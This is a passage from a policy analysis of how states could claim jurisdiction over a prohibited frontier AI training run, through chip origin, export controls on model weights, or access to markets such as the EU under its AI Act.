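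Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the supplier reports each month who received chips and what they received, including the model, quantity and TPP. Section 744.24 has no such exemption. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive 64,000 chips without a licence but needs one to rent 1,000 H100s to Tencent.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes another licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved entities. BIS also warns that it may tighten chip licences, blacklist companies or restrict imports from a country if that country tolerates evasion. Foreign governments have begun to respond.

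### Was renting already illegal?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. If computing power is a service, as BIS advised for over a decade, BIS's authority to require a licence for providing it is doubtful. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 act to remote use of controlled technology, and WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

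The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule. In the preamble, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". According to WilmerHale, BIS goes further on section 744.23, an older provision, maintaining that it already required a licence when a restricted company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data center, using more than 50% of its computing power. BIS advises companies that violated this requirement to report themselves.

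National Law Review interprets this as a claim that the ban dates from October 2023, when BIS first restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. On this reading, the 2023 restriction already covered a seller who shipped chips to Malaysia for a Chinese tenant, because the chips were "for" that tenant. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's position on earlier deployments "contestable".

The claim covers only some rentals. A Chinese customer using 30% of a data center wouldn't have triggered the older provision, whatever the size of the cluster. The claim would apply most clearly to a cluster that an operator bought for a single Chinese tenant, and such deals were common enough that a lot of money is at stake.

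The wording gives BIS's reading some support, since "for" can naturally mean for someone's benefit. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule that eased sales of certain chips to China, adds weak support. It requires buyers to screen customers and prevent "unauthorized remote access", but BIS can attach conditions to a licence without having power over the same conduct when no licence is involved.

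The history weakens BIS's position. BIS had published advice that renting did not involve an export, and companies planned around that advice. A&O Shearman says Chinese companies could rent abroad under the earlier controls. Even the rule's supporters tend to describe it as closing a gap. In the Select Committee on the CCP's press release *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the closing of loopholes that China had exploited "for years". If renting had been illegal since 2023, there would have been no loophole to close, because BIS could already have prosecuted it as a violation.

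BIS may already have this authority even though it supports the bill, because an agency may ask for a clearer law than it needs. Its case is fairly strong for new shipments, since it has always been able to refuse an export because of what the recipient will do with the item, including renting it out. Its case is weaker against an operator whose chips have been in Malaysia since 2024, because BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware. Penalties for contracts signed before November 2026 would be hardest to defend, because American courts dislike punishing people who had no fair notice of a rule.

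It may be a long time before a court rules on whether the origin of the chips is enough for jurisdiction. The 2018 act exempts most BIS decisions from the usual law on judicial review, so the question would most likely reach a court through a company challenging a penalty. Most companies would probably rather settle than risk losing their supply of chips.

### Bills in Congress

A new statute could end the dispute over future rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature, and WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026 that it had not become law. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

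Supporters of tighter chip controls have also looked to the annual defense bill, which usually passes and can carry measures that might not pass alone. One measure that could be added is the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026. It would give Congress time to review and block licences for advanced chips going to China and certain other countries, much as it can with arms sales. This would make it harder for a president to relax the controls quickly, but BIS would not learn from it who is renting chips in Malaysia.

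The location checks in the Chip Security Act, another candidate, would help BIS discover that someone had moved a chip from Malaysia to China. They wouldn't detect a remote rental, because the chip stays where its owner said it was. Neither bill replaces the Remote Access Security Act, the only one of the three that deals directly with BIS's power over rentals.

### What control over chips can reach

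Chip origin covers several cases that the earlier rules miss. A provider from a non-member state needs chips as much as an American one does. A developer that owns its cluster can't be refused service by a cloud company, but it still has to buy the hardware. Putting the cluster on a ship under a flag of convenience doesn't change who designed the chips. If Q is a member, it has some claim over the run even when H, P and N are all non-members.

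The claim is much easier to enforce before delivery than after. Q can stop a shipment by ordering its own chip designer to halt it. Once the chips are running in H, Nvidia has no general ability to switch them off, and Q can only threaten to withhold something the people involved will want later, usually more chips.

That threat should deter most cloud companies. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips in the example cost $1.9 billion, about five times what the developer pays in rent. An operator that wants to replace them in a few years has good reason to refuse the job. But a developer that has bought its own cluster and plans a single run has much less to fear, and might accept being blacklisted in exchange for the finished model.

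The US is also the only state that uses this kind of authority over advanced chips on such a scale. Other members of a treaty that relied on chip origin would depend on its continued cooperation, and its policy has changed several times in two years. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began considering them case by case, and in November it restricted renting. None of these changes needed another government's agreement. Such a treaty would have to stop the US from granting exemptions on its own, which no American administration is likely to accept easily.

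Other states could claim the same power. TSMC is in Taiwan, and a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. The Netherlands controls exports of those machines but doesn't claim authority over every chip made with them. If it did, and Taiwan and Japan made similar claims, a buyer would need to satisfy several governments, and none could waive the others' rules. China announced a similar rule in October 2025, which would have required licences for some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, but suspended it for a year in November.

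### The incentive to build other chips

Each restriction on American chips gives buyers a reason to look for chips from elsewhere. Satellites offer a precedent. In 1999 the US began to treat commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, which in practice kept satellites with American parts off Chinese rockets. The French manufacturer Alcatel responded with a model that had no controlled American parts. China launched one, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

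American manufacturers blamed the controls for lost sales, and often cited a fall in their share of the world market from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The figure probably overstates the effect, because 1995 was four years before the change and a telecoms slump cut orders after 2001. The European alternative was also less independent of American parts than its makers believed. In 2013 the US State Department found that Aeroflex, an American supplier, had wrongly exported controlled components that ended up in the European satellites, and Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million. Thales gave up the product line. The US moved most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list in 2014.

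Advanced chips are harder to replace than satellite parts, but the potential market is much bigger and China has been trying to replace them for years. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The 910C is rated at roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed, so that output would equal about 470,000 H100s, enough for seven clusters like the one in the example. The 2026 figure is only a plan, and linking so many chips for training is difficult. Huawei's planned output is also small beside the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, but it still matters because a single cluster can be enough to defeat a ban on frontier runs.

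US law may also cover Huawei's chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips, the family that includes the 910C, risked violating US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a licence. The November 2026 rule adds controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips for outside designers. Holland & Knight note that these controls will also disrupt some designers in friendly countries, including Israel, who may now want suppliers that don't use American equipment. But BIS can't stop a shipment from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data center, and a blacklist would have little effect on a company that already does without American chips.

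Much therefore depends on whether China joins the agreement. If it stays out, members can't cut off the supply of Huawei's chips, and each tightening of American controls increases demand for them. In Finke's scenario, China joins along with the members of NATO and could control exports and rentals of Huawei's chips as the US does Nvidia's. A developer in N would then struggle to get 64,000 advanced chips from any country outside the agreement, although chips sold before the agreement began would remain wherever their owners had put them.

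## Jurisdiction by where the weights go

A fifth possible rule bases jurisdiction on the file of weights that a training run produces, whoever owns the chips. The decisive act is then sending the weights out of a country rather than computing them there. In the example, the 90 days of training in H would have no legal consequences of their own, but the half hour the developer then spends copying two terabytes of weights to N would.

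The state that the weights leave has the strongest claim, because it can forbid anyone on its territory to send them. In the example this is H, as under the territorial rule, but H would act after the run instead of during it. If the developer has a checkpoint in a third country, that country can also forbid its onward transfer. N could refuse to let the weights in, though it has no reason to. Under an agreement, members would promise not to let large models go to non-members, so H would have to stop the copy to N only if H had joined.

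### What counts as an export of weights

An export of weights is better defined as any act that gives someone in another country a usable copy, or the means to make one. The ordinary export control test, whether something has crossed a border, works badly for weights. An unreadable copy can cross a border without helping anyone there, and an engineer abroad can gain control of a copy that hasn't moved.

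Suppose an American developer copies a model to its own servers in Norway to give European users faster answers. The developer still owns the model, but technicians in Norway could copy the disks and the Norwegian police could seize them, so this is an export. BIS took a similar view in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule. It found a risk of theft or diversion wherever an advanced model went, even to a vetted company in an allied country, but accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. A sensible rule would count the Norwegian copy as an export but permit it, provided the developer protects it.

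An encrypted backup sent abroad is exported only when someone there gets the key, because nobody can use it without one. US export rules broadly follow this approach. They exempt technology that the sender has encrypted from end to end to a set standard, as long as nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country, and they control the release of keys separately. For weights, the exemption is mostly useful for backups, because chips have to decrypt a model to run it. It might also cover a running model if the weights are decrypted only inside the secure areas on recent chips and nobody at the site could extract the key.

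An employer can export weights to a foreign employee without sending a file. An engineer who works from N and has permission to download the weights can already copy them, so the export takes place when the employer grants that permission. The permission is also easier to check than a file transfer, because a company keeps a list of who has access.

An engineer from N who works at the American headquarters is a harder case. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the AI Diffusion Rule made an exception for permanent regular employees of companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a favoured country. Without that exception, American laboratories might have needed licences for many of their own researchers. The definition above doesn't cover this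 engineer until they leave with a copy or log in from abroad, so until then the problem is left to the laboratory's security staff. That seems the better choice for a treaty, since members will want to keep hiring foreigners.

If the weights never leave the cluster and users abroad only send queries, nobody has exported the weights. Those users may still get most of what they want from the model, and with enough of its answers they could train an imitation, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing. But treating every answer as an export of weights would extend the rule to any chatbot with foreign users, so selling access needs a separate rule.

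Open publication is the largest possible export under this definition, because it gives everyone a usable copy. US export rules, by contrast, do not cover published technology.

### Classification 4E091

US export rules sort controlled items into numbered classes. The AI Diffusion Rule created a new class for model weights, 4E091, which remains the most detailed attempt to control them. BIS chose to control weights rather than code because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, while producing new weights for an advanced model takes a large cluster of advanced chips.

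The class covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. The example run, at 2 × 10^26, would qualify if the developer kept the weights private. Perkins Coie describes a further exclusion for closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model. This exclusion could raise the threshold. If someone published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the example model would leave the class, because restricting a model does little good when anyone can download a better one. Applying the exclusion requires estimating the operations needed to match the open model, and that number changes as training methods improve.

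A companion provision, section 734.9(l), applied the foreign direct product rule to weights that developers abroad had trained on chips under US control. If the chips in H were Nvidia's, the copy sent to N could have needed a US licence even though no American company had taken part in the run. The US claimed authority over foreign-made chips as products of American technology, and this provision extended that claim to models as products of the chips.

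BIS required a licence to send such weights to any user in any country. The law firm King & Spalding explains that an exception covered transfers to or within 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and Norway. The list left out Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Israel and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, so a developer could have used the exception to send weights to Berlin but not to Warsaw. In deciding on a licence, BIS would consider how sensitive the destination was, how well the model performed and what security the recipient had promised.

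The rule also restricted training directly, through conditions that BIS attached to a general authorisation for data center companies to receive chips. A company that accepted these conditions could not train a 4E091 model, even partly, outside the favoured countries without further permission. It also could not rent out computing power for that purpose to a customer headquartered outside those countries. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, was allowed up to 25% of the original operations. For the example model that is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of a whole run at the threshold. The conditions didn't prohibit letting customers query a model.

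In practice, BIS combined the destination of the weights with the location of the cluster and the nationality of the customer. It had good reason to, because requiring a licence to move the weights out of a country would do little to protect them if an approved company could train the model in a place where BIS feared theft.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would repeal the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

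The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. CustomsMobile's copy, last checked on 26 August 2026, still showed the data center conditions and their references to 4E091. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes uncertainty in this period about whether parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance still applied. According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed the class and section 734.9(l) on 19 November 2026.

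Treaty drafters can borrow the wording of 4E091, but BIS never enforced it, so there is no evidence from it about whether officials could detect an unlicensed transfer, or how often developers would have moved their storage or published a model to avoid applying for a license.

Some controls on American weights survived the repeal. The Entity List usually bars unlicensed transfers of any item subject to US export rules, so a developer would usually need a licence to send a closed model to Megaspeed. BIS also has a procedure for quickly controlling technology that isn't yet on its lists. In January 2020 it used this procedure to require a licence for every destination except Canada for certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. It could probably control a single AI model in the same way.

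China has used the same kind of power. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to its list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance could no longer hand over TikTok's recommendation algorithm without Chinese approval, wherever the buyer was. Beijing's authority applied to the transfer and didn't depend on who had trained the system or whose chips they had used.

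### The model-supply clause of November 2026

The November 2026 rule does not control weights, but it takes some account of where they go. The licence requirement in section 744.24 applies to computing power provided "to or for" restricted companies, such as those with headquarters in China. In the preamble, the commentary printed before the regulation, BIS explains that a data center can be providing computing power "for" a restricted company even if the customer renting the chips comes from somewhere else.

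Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer distinguishes three situations, in which the customer is training a model for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or merely providing models to the company. The first two describe contract work, while the third covers a developer that trains a model for its own purposes and later finds a Chinese buyer.

In a hypothetical case, a Singapore developer with no Chinese owners rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, which total about 158 million TPP, 13 times the rule's threshold. The developer trains a model and, while still renting the chips, contracts to supply a copy to a bank in Shanghai. If the Malaysian operator learns of the contract, it apparently needs a US licence to keep serving the developer. The developer needs no licence for the weights, so BIS controls the transfer indirectly, by threatening the developer's supply of computing power.

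The wording leaves at least two questions open. One is whether the customer has to use the rented chips to train or supply the model. Holland & Knight quote the preamble as covering a customer "providing SI models to a D:5 company" (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is the term the US government now uses for AI). Read literally, this would include a developer that trained the bank's model in Japan years ago and rents the Malaysian chips for something else. Jones Day summarise the clause more narrowly, as applying when customers use the remote access to train or supply the models. Jones Day's reading fits the regulation better, because chips that were not used for the bank's model are hardly providing computing power "for" the bank.

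"Providing" a model clearly includes handing over the weights, but it might also include letting the bank query a model that stays in Malaysia. That reading would make the restriction much wider, and stricter than the Diffusion Rule's data center conditions, which allowed such access.

Both questions would be easier to answer if BIS had put the clause in the regulation instead of the preamble. A preamble helps courts interpret a rule, but a company facing a penalty could argue that the regulation uses the word "for", and that nobody would ordinarily describe a model developed for general sale as made for one later buyer.

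The rule leaves another gap if the Singapore developer finishes training, gives up the chips and finds its Chinese buyer a month later, because the operator then has no rental left to license. According to National Law Review, the rule also doesn't cover clusters in the United States. On that reading, a developer could train in Texas and send the weights to an ordinary company in Shanghai without a licence under 4E091, which no longer exists, or section 744.24.

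### Why regulate the model at all?

The main argument for this rule is that a training run does harm through the model it produces. Weights that stay on a locked disk can't help anyone attack a power grid or design a pathogen. The danger depends on who gets them, so regulating the recipients addresses it more directly than regulating electricity or chips.

The rule also works well for complicated runs, because even if a developer uses chips from three companies in five countries, somebody eventually has to hold the finished weights. It remains useful after the run, when authority over the cluster no longer helps, because a member could control who receives a model for as long as the model is worth having.

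The argument is weaker if the danger begins before the weights leave H. The draft treaty aims to prevent the creation of a certain kind of model, so it has already failed by day 90. The developer can also run the model on the cluster that trained it. An export ban could deter training in advance if the developer needs the weights at home, because a developer that expects H to keep them has little reason to spend $390 million on producing them. But the developer could leave the weights in H and query them from N. To prevent that, H would have to cut off access to the cluster, and it would then be using the territorial rule.

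A developer could also avoid a threshold based on training computation by exporting a model that falls below it. On day 44 the example run has used about 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the limit. The developer can legally copy that checkpoint to N and finish the training there, if it has the chips in N. It could also train a small model on the large one's answers and export only the small model, which might need a tenth of the computation and still do much of what the large one does. Drafters could also count the computation used to train any parent model, but an inspector can't tell from a model's weights which models it was derived from and would have to rely on the developer's records.

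### Copying and publishing

Export controls on weights are also hard to enforce because weights are easy to copy. The example model fits on a drive the size of a phone. Over a network, the transfer looks much like any other encrypted traffic, and its two terabytes wouldn't stand out at a data center that serves many customers.

The operator can make copying slower. If it limits all traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits a second, sending the model takes

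(2 × 10^12 × 8) ÷ 10^7 = 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18 days. At six bytes a word, the same line can still carry more than 200,000 words of answers a second, so ordinary users wouldn't notice the limit. A thief could round the weights to a quarter of their size, which loses some quality, and finish in under five days. That still gives the operator time to notice. The method works best against thieves, though. A developer exporting its own model would have to be unable to lift the limit, which means that the provider or the host state must control it.

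Governments have controlled blueprints and technical data for decades despite similar problems, mostly by punishing the companies they catch. Large AI developers have assets to lose and employees who might report them, so the threat of penalties should deter many of them. The threat deters less when the sender is in a non-member state or the recipient needs only one transfer.

Open publication is the most serious weakness of the rule. Under 4E091, a developer needed a licence to send its model's weights to a hospital in Warsaw but not to publish them openly. A developer that expected a refusal could have published the weights instead. Commercial developers rarely want to, because they would lose exclusive use of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer with state funding, or one trying to undercut a competitor, may not mind.

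The US faced this problem with encryption in the 1990s. Its rules restricted the export of encryption software but not of printed books, so supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, published the source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. Whether model weights are speech remains unsettled, because people don't read them as they read source code.

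A treaty could formally close the gap by treating first publication as an export to every country and requiring prior permission. Members could enforce this against their own developers, and H could enforce it against anyone using a cluster on its territory. But once the weights reach N, the developer can publish them from there, and companies in member states can download them like everyone else.

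## Jurisdiction by the market where the model is sold

Once N's developer has the weights at home, the members of an agreement may no longer have jurisdiction through the data center, the cloud company or the chips, but they can still control sales on their own territory. Under a market rule, anyone who offers a model in a state must meet that state's law, wherever the model was trained. A member could bar the developer from selling the example model to local hospitals and banks because the training run exceeded the limit.

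States treat most imports this way. A car built in Japan has to meet European safety rules before it can be sold in Europe, and Japan doesn't regard that as interference with its factories. A training cap is harder to apply to imports because it concerns how the developer made the model, and an inspector can't determine the total training FLOP from the weights. But the state where the model is sold can require the seller to prove compliance. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, can refuse drugs from a foreign factory that won't admit its inspectors.

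### What counts as selling a model in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most developed market rule for large models. (In the Act, a model's "provider" is its developer, not a cloud company.) The Act's scope clause, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever they are established. It also covers some foreign companies that use AI systems, if people in the Union use the output. A consultancy in N that ran an AI system there and sent the results to a client in Berlin could therefore come under the Act.

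Placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, in the course of business, even for free. According to Rättzén's *Location Is All You Need* (2024), a model can be placed on the market even if nobody has used it yet. The Commission published its interpretation in July 2025 in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which don't bind the courts but are the basis for its enforcement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can place a model on the market by offering it for download, through a cloud service, as part of an application, or through an interface that lets customers' software query it. N's developer could therefore place its model on the EU market without sending the weights there.

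Rättzén thought a developer might avoid the Act by supplying its model only to companies outside Europe, which would build it into their own products and sell those in the EU. The guidelines mostly close this gap. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the developer stays responsible unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If it has, the guidelines treat the company that brings the product into the EU as the model's provider, so that company has to document a training run it didn't conduct.

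### The 10^25 threshold

Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses a "systemic risk". Unless the developer successfully rebuts this presumption, it must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. But the Act doesn't limit the size of training runs, so the example run, at 20 times the threshold, could be lawful.

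The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The example run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 5, so a developer that planned to sell in the EU would have to report it by day 19 at the latest, before the run reaches 10^26 FLOP on day 45. A market rule can give some warning during training. But that warning depends on the developer's plans, and officials would find it hard to disprove a developer's claim that it hadn't yet decided where to sell.

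A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative established in the EU before it places a model on the market, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative keeps the technical documents and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. This gives officials a contact in Europe but probably few assets to seize, because fines under the model rules fall on the developer.

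### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, require changes, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) says the Commission can also evaluate a model before release.

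The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised this possibility for "extreme cases" on 11 September 2026, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. A recall should work for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

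So far the Commission has mostly requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Mondaq article describes one set of requests about security and outside evaluations, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another sent to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

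Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients of the requests and that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October. A request doesn't establish a violation. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined any developer or ordered a withdrawal under these powers.

The Commission can question Chinese developers because they offer models in Europe, even if they have no offices there. Collecting a fine from them could be much harder. In 2022 Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million for breaking data protection law. Clearview maintained that it did no business in the EU and wasn't subject to EU law. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't shown that it had complied. If a developer has no European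 assets, the Commission's main way to enforce its rules is to bar the developer's models from the European market.

The AI Office may also be short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, informal technical talks with developers remain the first choice, and formal powers are for cases where talks aren't enough.

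### Copyright rules for training abroad

The AI Act also regulates one aspect of training done outside Europe. EU law allows companies to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the copyright owner has not opted out. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. According to recital 106, in the Act's preamble, this requirement applies wherever the copying took place, whereas Getty Images had no such rule to rely on in its London case.

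The recital's stated purpose is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under "lower copyright standards" elsewhere. Rättzén considers this a sound reason. Without such a rule, a developer could copy works in a permissive country and sell the model in countries that forbid the copying.

But Rättzén also sees a considerable risk that the rule conflicts with the territorial limits of copyright. Copying in Texas can infringe only American copyright, even if the model is later sold in Paris. Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, only the law of the country where someone claims protection governs the extent of that protection. Rättzén argues that the EU is displacing foreign law if it applies European opt-outs to copying that took place entirely abroad.

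The EU could reply that it is regulating the sale of AI models, not foreign copyright. On a narrow reading, the AI Act only requires a developer to have a copyright policy, and a developer that breaks this rule faces a fine rather than having to pay damages to the copyright owner. Rättzén finds the distinction between regulating sales and regulating copyright rather artificial, since the policy has to follow the substance of EU copyright law.

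A further, practical objection is that developers usually train a large model only once, so they can't easily use different data for each market. If many states apply their own copyright rules to the same run, developers have to follow the strictest combination or leave some markets. A developer that follows American fair-use law, which differs from EU law but isn't necessarily weaker, still has to respect European opt-outs.

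Rättzén suggests making the sale of the model the infringing act. Patent law already does this for products made by a patented process. The US, for example, can treat importing such a product as infringement even though it was made abroad. The Paris Convention, a patent treaty, expressly allows this protection, and Rättzén thinks copyright may need a similar clause.

A compute cap would raise fewer legal problems, because no treaty reserves the regulation of training runs to the state where they happen. Members of an agreement could also expressly permit one another to exclude models based on how developers trained them. N and H wouldn't have consented to this, but members would be regulating sales on their own territory, which is a strong basis for jurisdiction.

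The EU has regulated foreign production through its market before. Since 2013 its cosmetics rules have banned the sale of products tested on animals, including those tested abroad. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban can apply to tests done to satisfy a foreign law, if the company uses the results to prove that the product is safe for the EU market. A company could therefore test a cream on animals to satisfy Chinese law and still sell it in the EU if it had other proof of safety. A developer would have no such option under a training cap, because it can't separate the model from the run that produced it.

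### California, New York and China

Other laws use somewhat different connecting factors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California, so a court might have to decide how much connection to the state is enough for the law to apply. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send California summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, whether or not they sell those models.

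New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so either a territorial or a market connection to the state was enough.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the national internet regulator direct other agencies to take technical measures against it, which would probably mean blocking it. China can block a service without the developer's cooperation because it already filters foreign internet traffic.

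South Korea's AI Basic Act goes further than a strict market rule. Rättzén quotes it as covering "any acts conducted abroad that affect the domestic market or users", which is an effects test. N's developer might fall under the Act without selling anything in Korea, for example if someone used the model to attack Korean companies.

### Certifying states instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify states instead of individual developers. The body would check whether a state's laws and enforcement met an agreed standard. Certified states would then ban imports from uncertified states if the products contained AI or had AI in their supply chains. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states, and the body could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

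A market rule threatens the developer's sales, while certification also threatens those of other companies in N. A software exporter that had never trained a large model could lose its foreign customers because N tolerated one prohibited run, so it would have good reason to press N's government to join the agreement or stop the developer. This could work even if the developer kept its model private, as long as inspectors learned about the run.

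The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly rates foreign governments on how well they supervise their airlines. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, which prevented Mexican airlines from adding routes to the US, however safe each airline was. Mexico changed its aviation law and recovered its rating in September 2023. This is encouraging evidence that market access can influence a government, although it took more than two years and Mexico had no strategic reason to refuse.

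Tracing AI through a supply chain would be much harder than identifying an airline. A car company could use a prohibited model to design an engine, and the engine would show no sign of it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, faced this problem with imports from non-parties that were made with those chemicals but didn't contain them. In 1993 they decided that restricting such products wasn't feasible. A narrower ban on AI models and services would be easier to enforce, but it would put less pressure on N.

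Certified states would also have to comply with trade law. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the US hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. It accepted the ban's purpose but found that the US had applied it unfairly, and in 2001 it upheld a more flexible version. An AI scheme would be more likely to survive a similar challenge if N could qualify through its own effective controls, without copying the members' laws.

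### A model that nobody sells

If the developer keeps the model for its own use and stays out of the EU market, the AI Act may never apply. But the Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as covered, including use in processes essential to a product or service for other people. A company that used the model to handle its European customers' insurance claims would probably be within the Act, while one that used it only to research its next model would have a good argument that it wasn't.

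State use is a clearer gap. Suppose N's government pays for the run and gives the finished model to its intelligence service. Nobody offers the model to European customers, so there is no sale to restrict. Even within the EU, the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military or national-security purposes, as summarised in DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act*. An agreement that relied on market access would therefore miss some of the projects that worried its members most.

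Timing is a problem even when the developer wants to sell the model, because the run is usually over by the time a member refuses permission. Early notification helps if the member can persuade H to act before day 45. If H is outside the agreement and won't cooperate, the member may have several weeks' notice and still be unable to stop the run.

### Whether losing a market deters developers

Commercial developers train models to sell them, so a sales ban could prevent a training run if developers expect the ban. Suppose a model would cost $390 million to train and would earn $1 billion worldwide before deducting that cost. The developer could still recover the cost if the markets banning the model accounted for up to 61% of those earnings. If it had no other project, only a ban across a very large group of markets would make the run unprofitable.

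The threat is much stronger if the developer can train a smaller, legal model instead. Suppose a run just under 10^26 FLOP costs $195 million and produces a model that earns $1 billion worldwide, while the prohibited model would earn $1.3 billion with every market open. Let s be the share of earnings that comes from members. The prohibited run is more profitable only if

(1 − s) × $1,300 million − $390 million > $1,000 million − $195 million,

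which means that s must be below about 8%. With these invented but plausible figures, a group of countries with a tenth of the market could make the legal model the better choice. A much larger advantage for the prohibited model would change the result, and so would a developer's belief that members would relent once their own companies wanted access.

Fines are a weaker deterrent than the loss of sales. For a new company with little turnover, the EU's maximum fine is €15 million, about 4% of the $390 million cost of the training run. For an established company, the maximum is 3% of turnover, which equals the cost of the run only at annual sales of $13 billion.

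There is fairly good evidence that developers will change their behaviour to keep access to a large market. Rättzén describes the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU standards to sell to the EU's hundreds of millions of consumers. The Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among them. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land, but it still has to comply with the Act. In 2023, after Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, OpenAI suspended the service there and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy information and age checks.

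These measures are a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a frontier run, so they are weak evidence that a sales ban would prevent such a run. No state has yet closed its market to models above a certain size. Meta set a less encouraging precedent in July 2024, when it said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. It released the first of them elsewhere that September, under a licence that excluded companies based in the EU.

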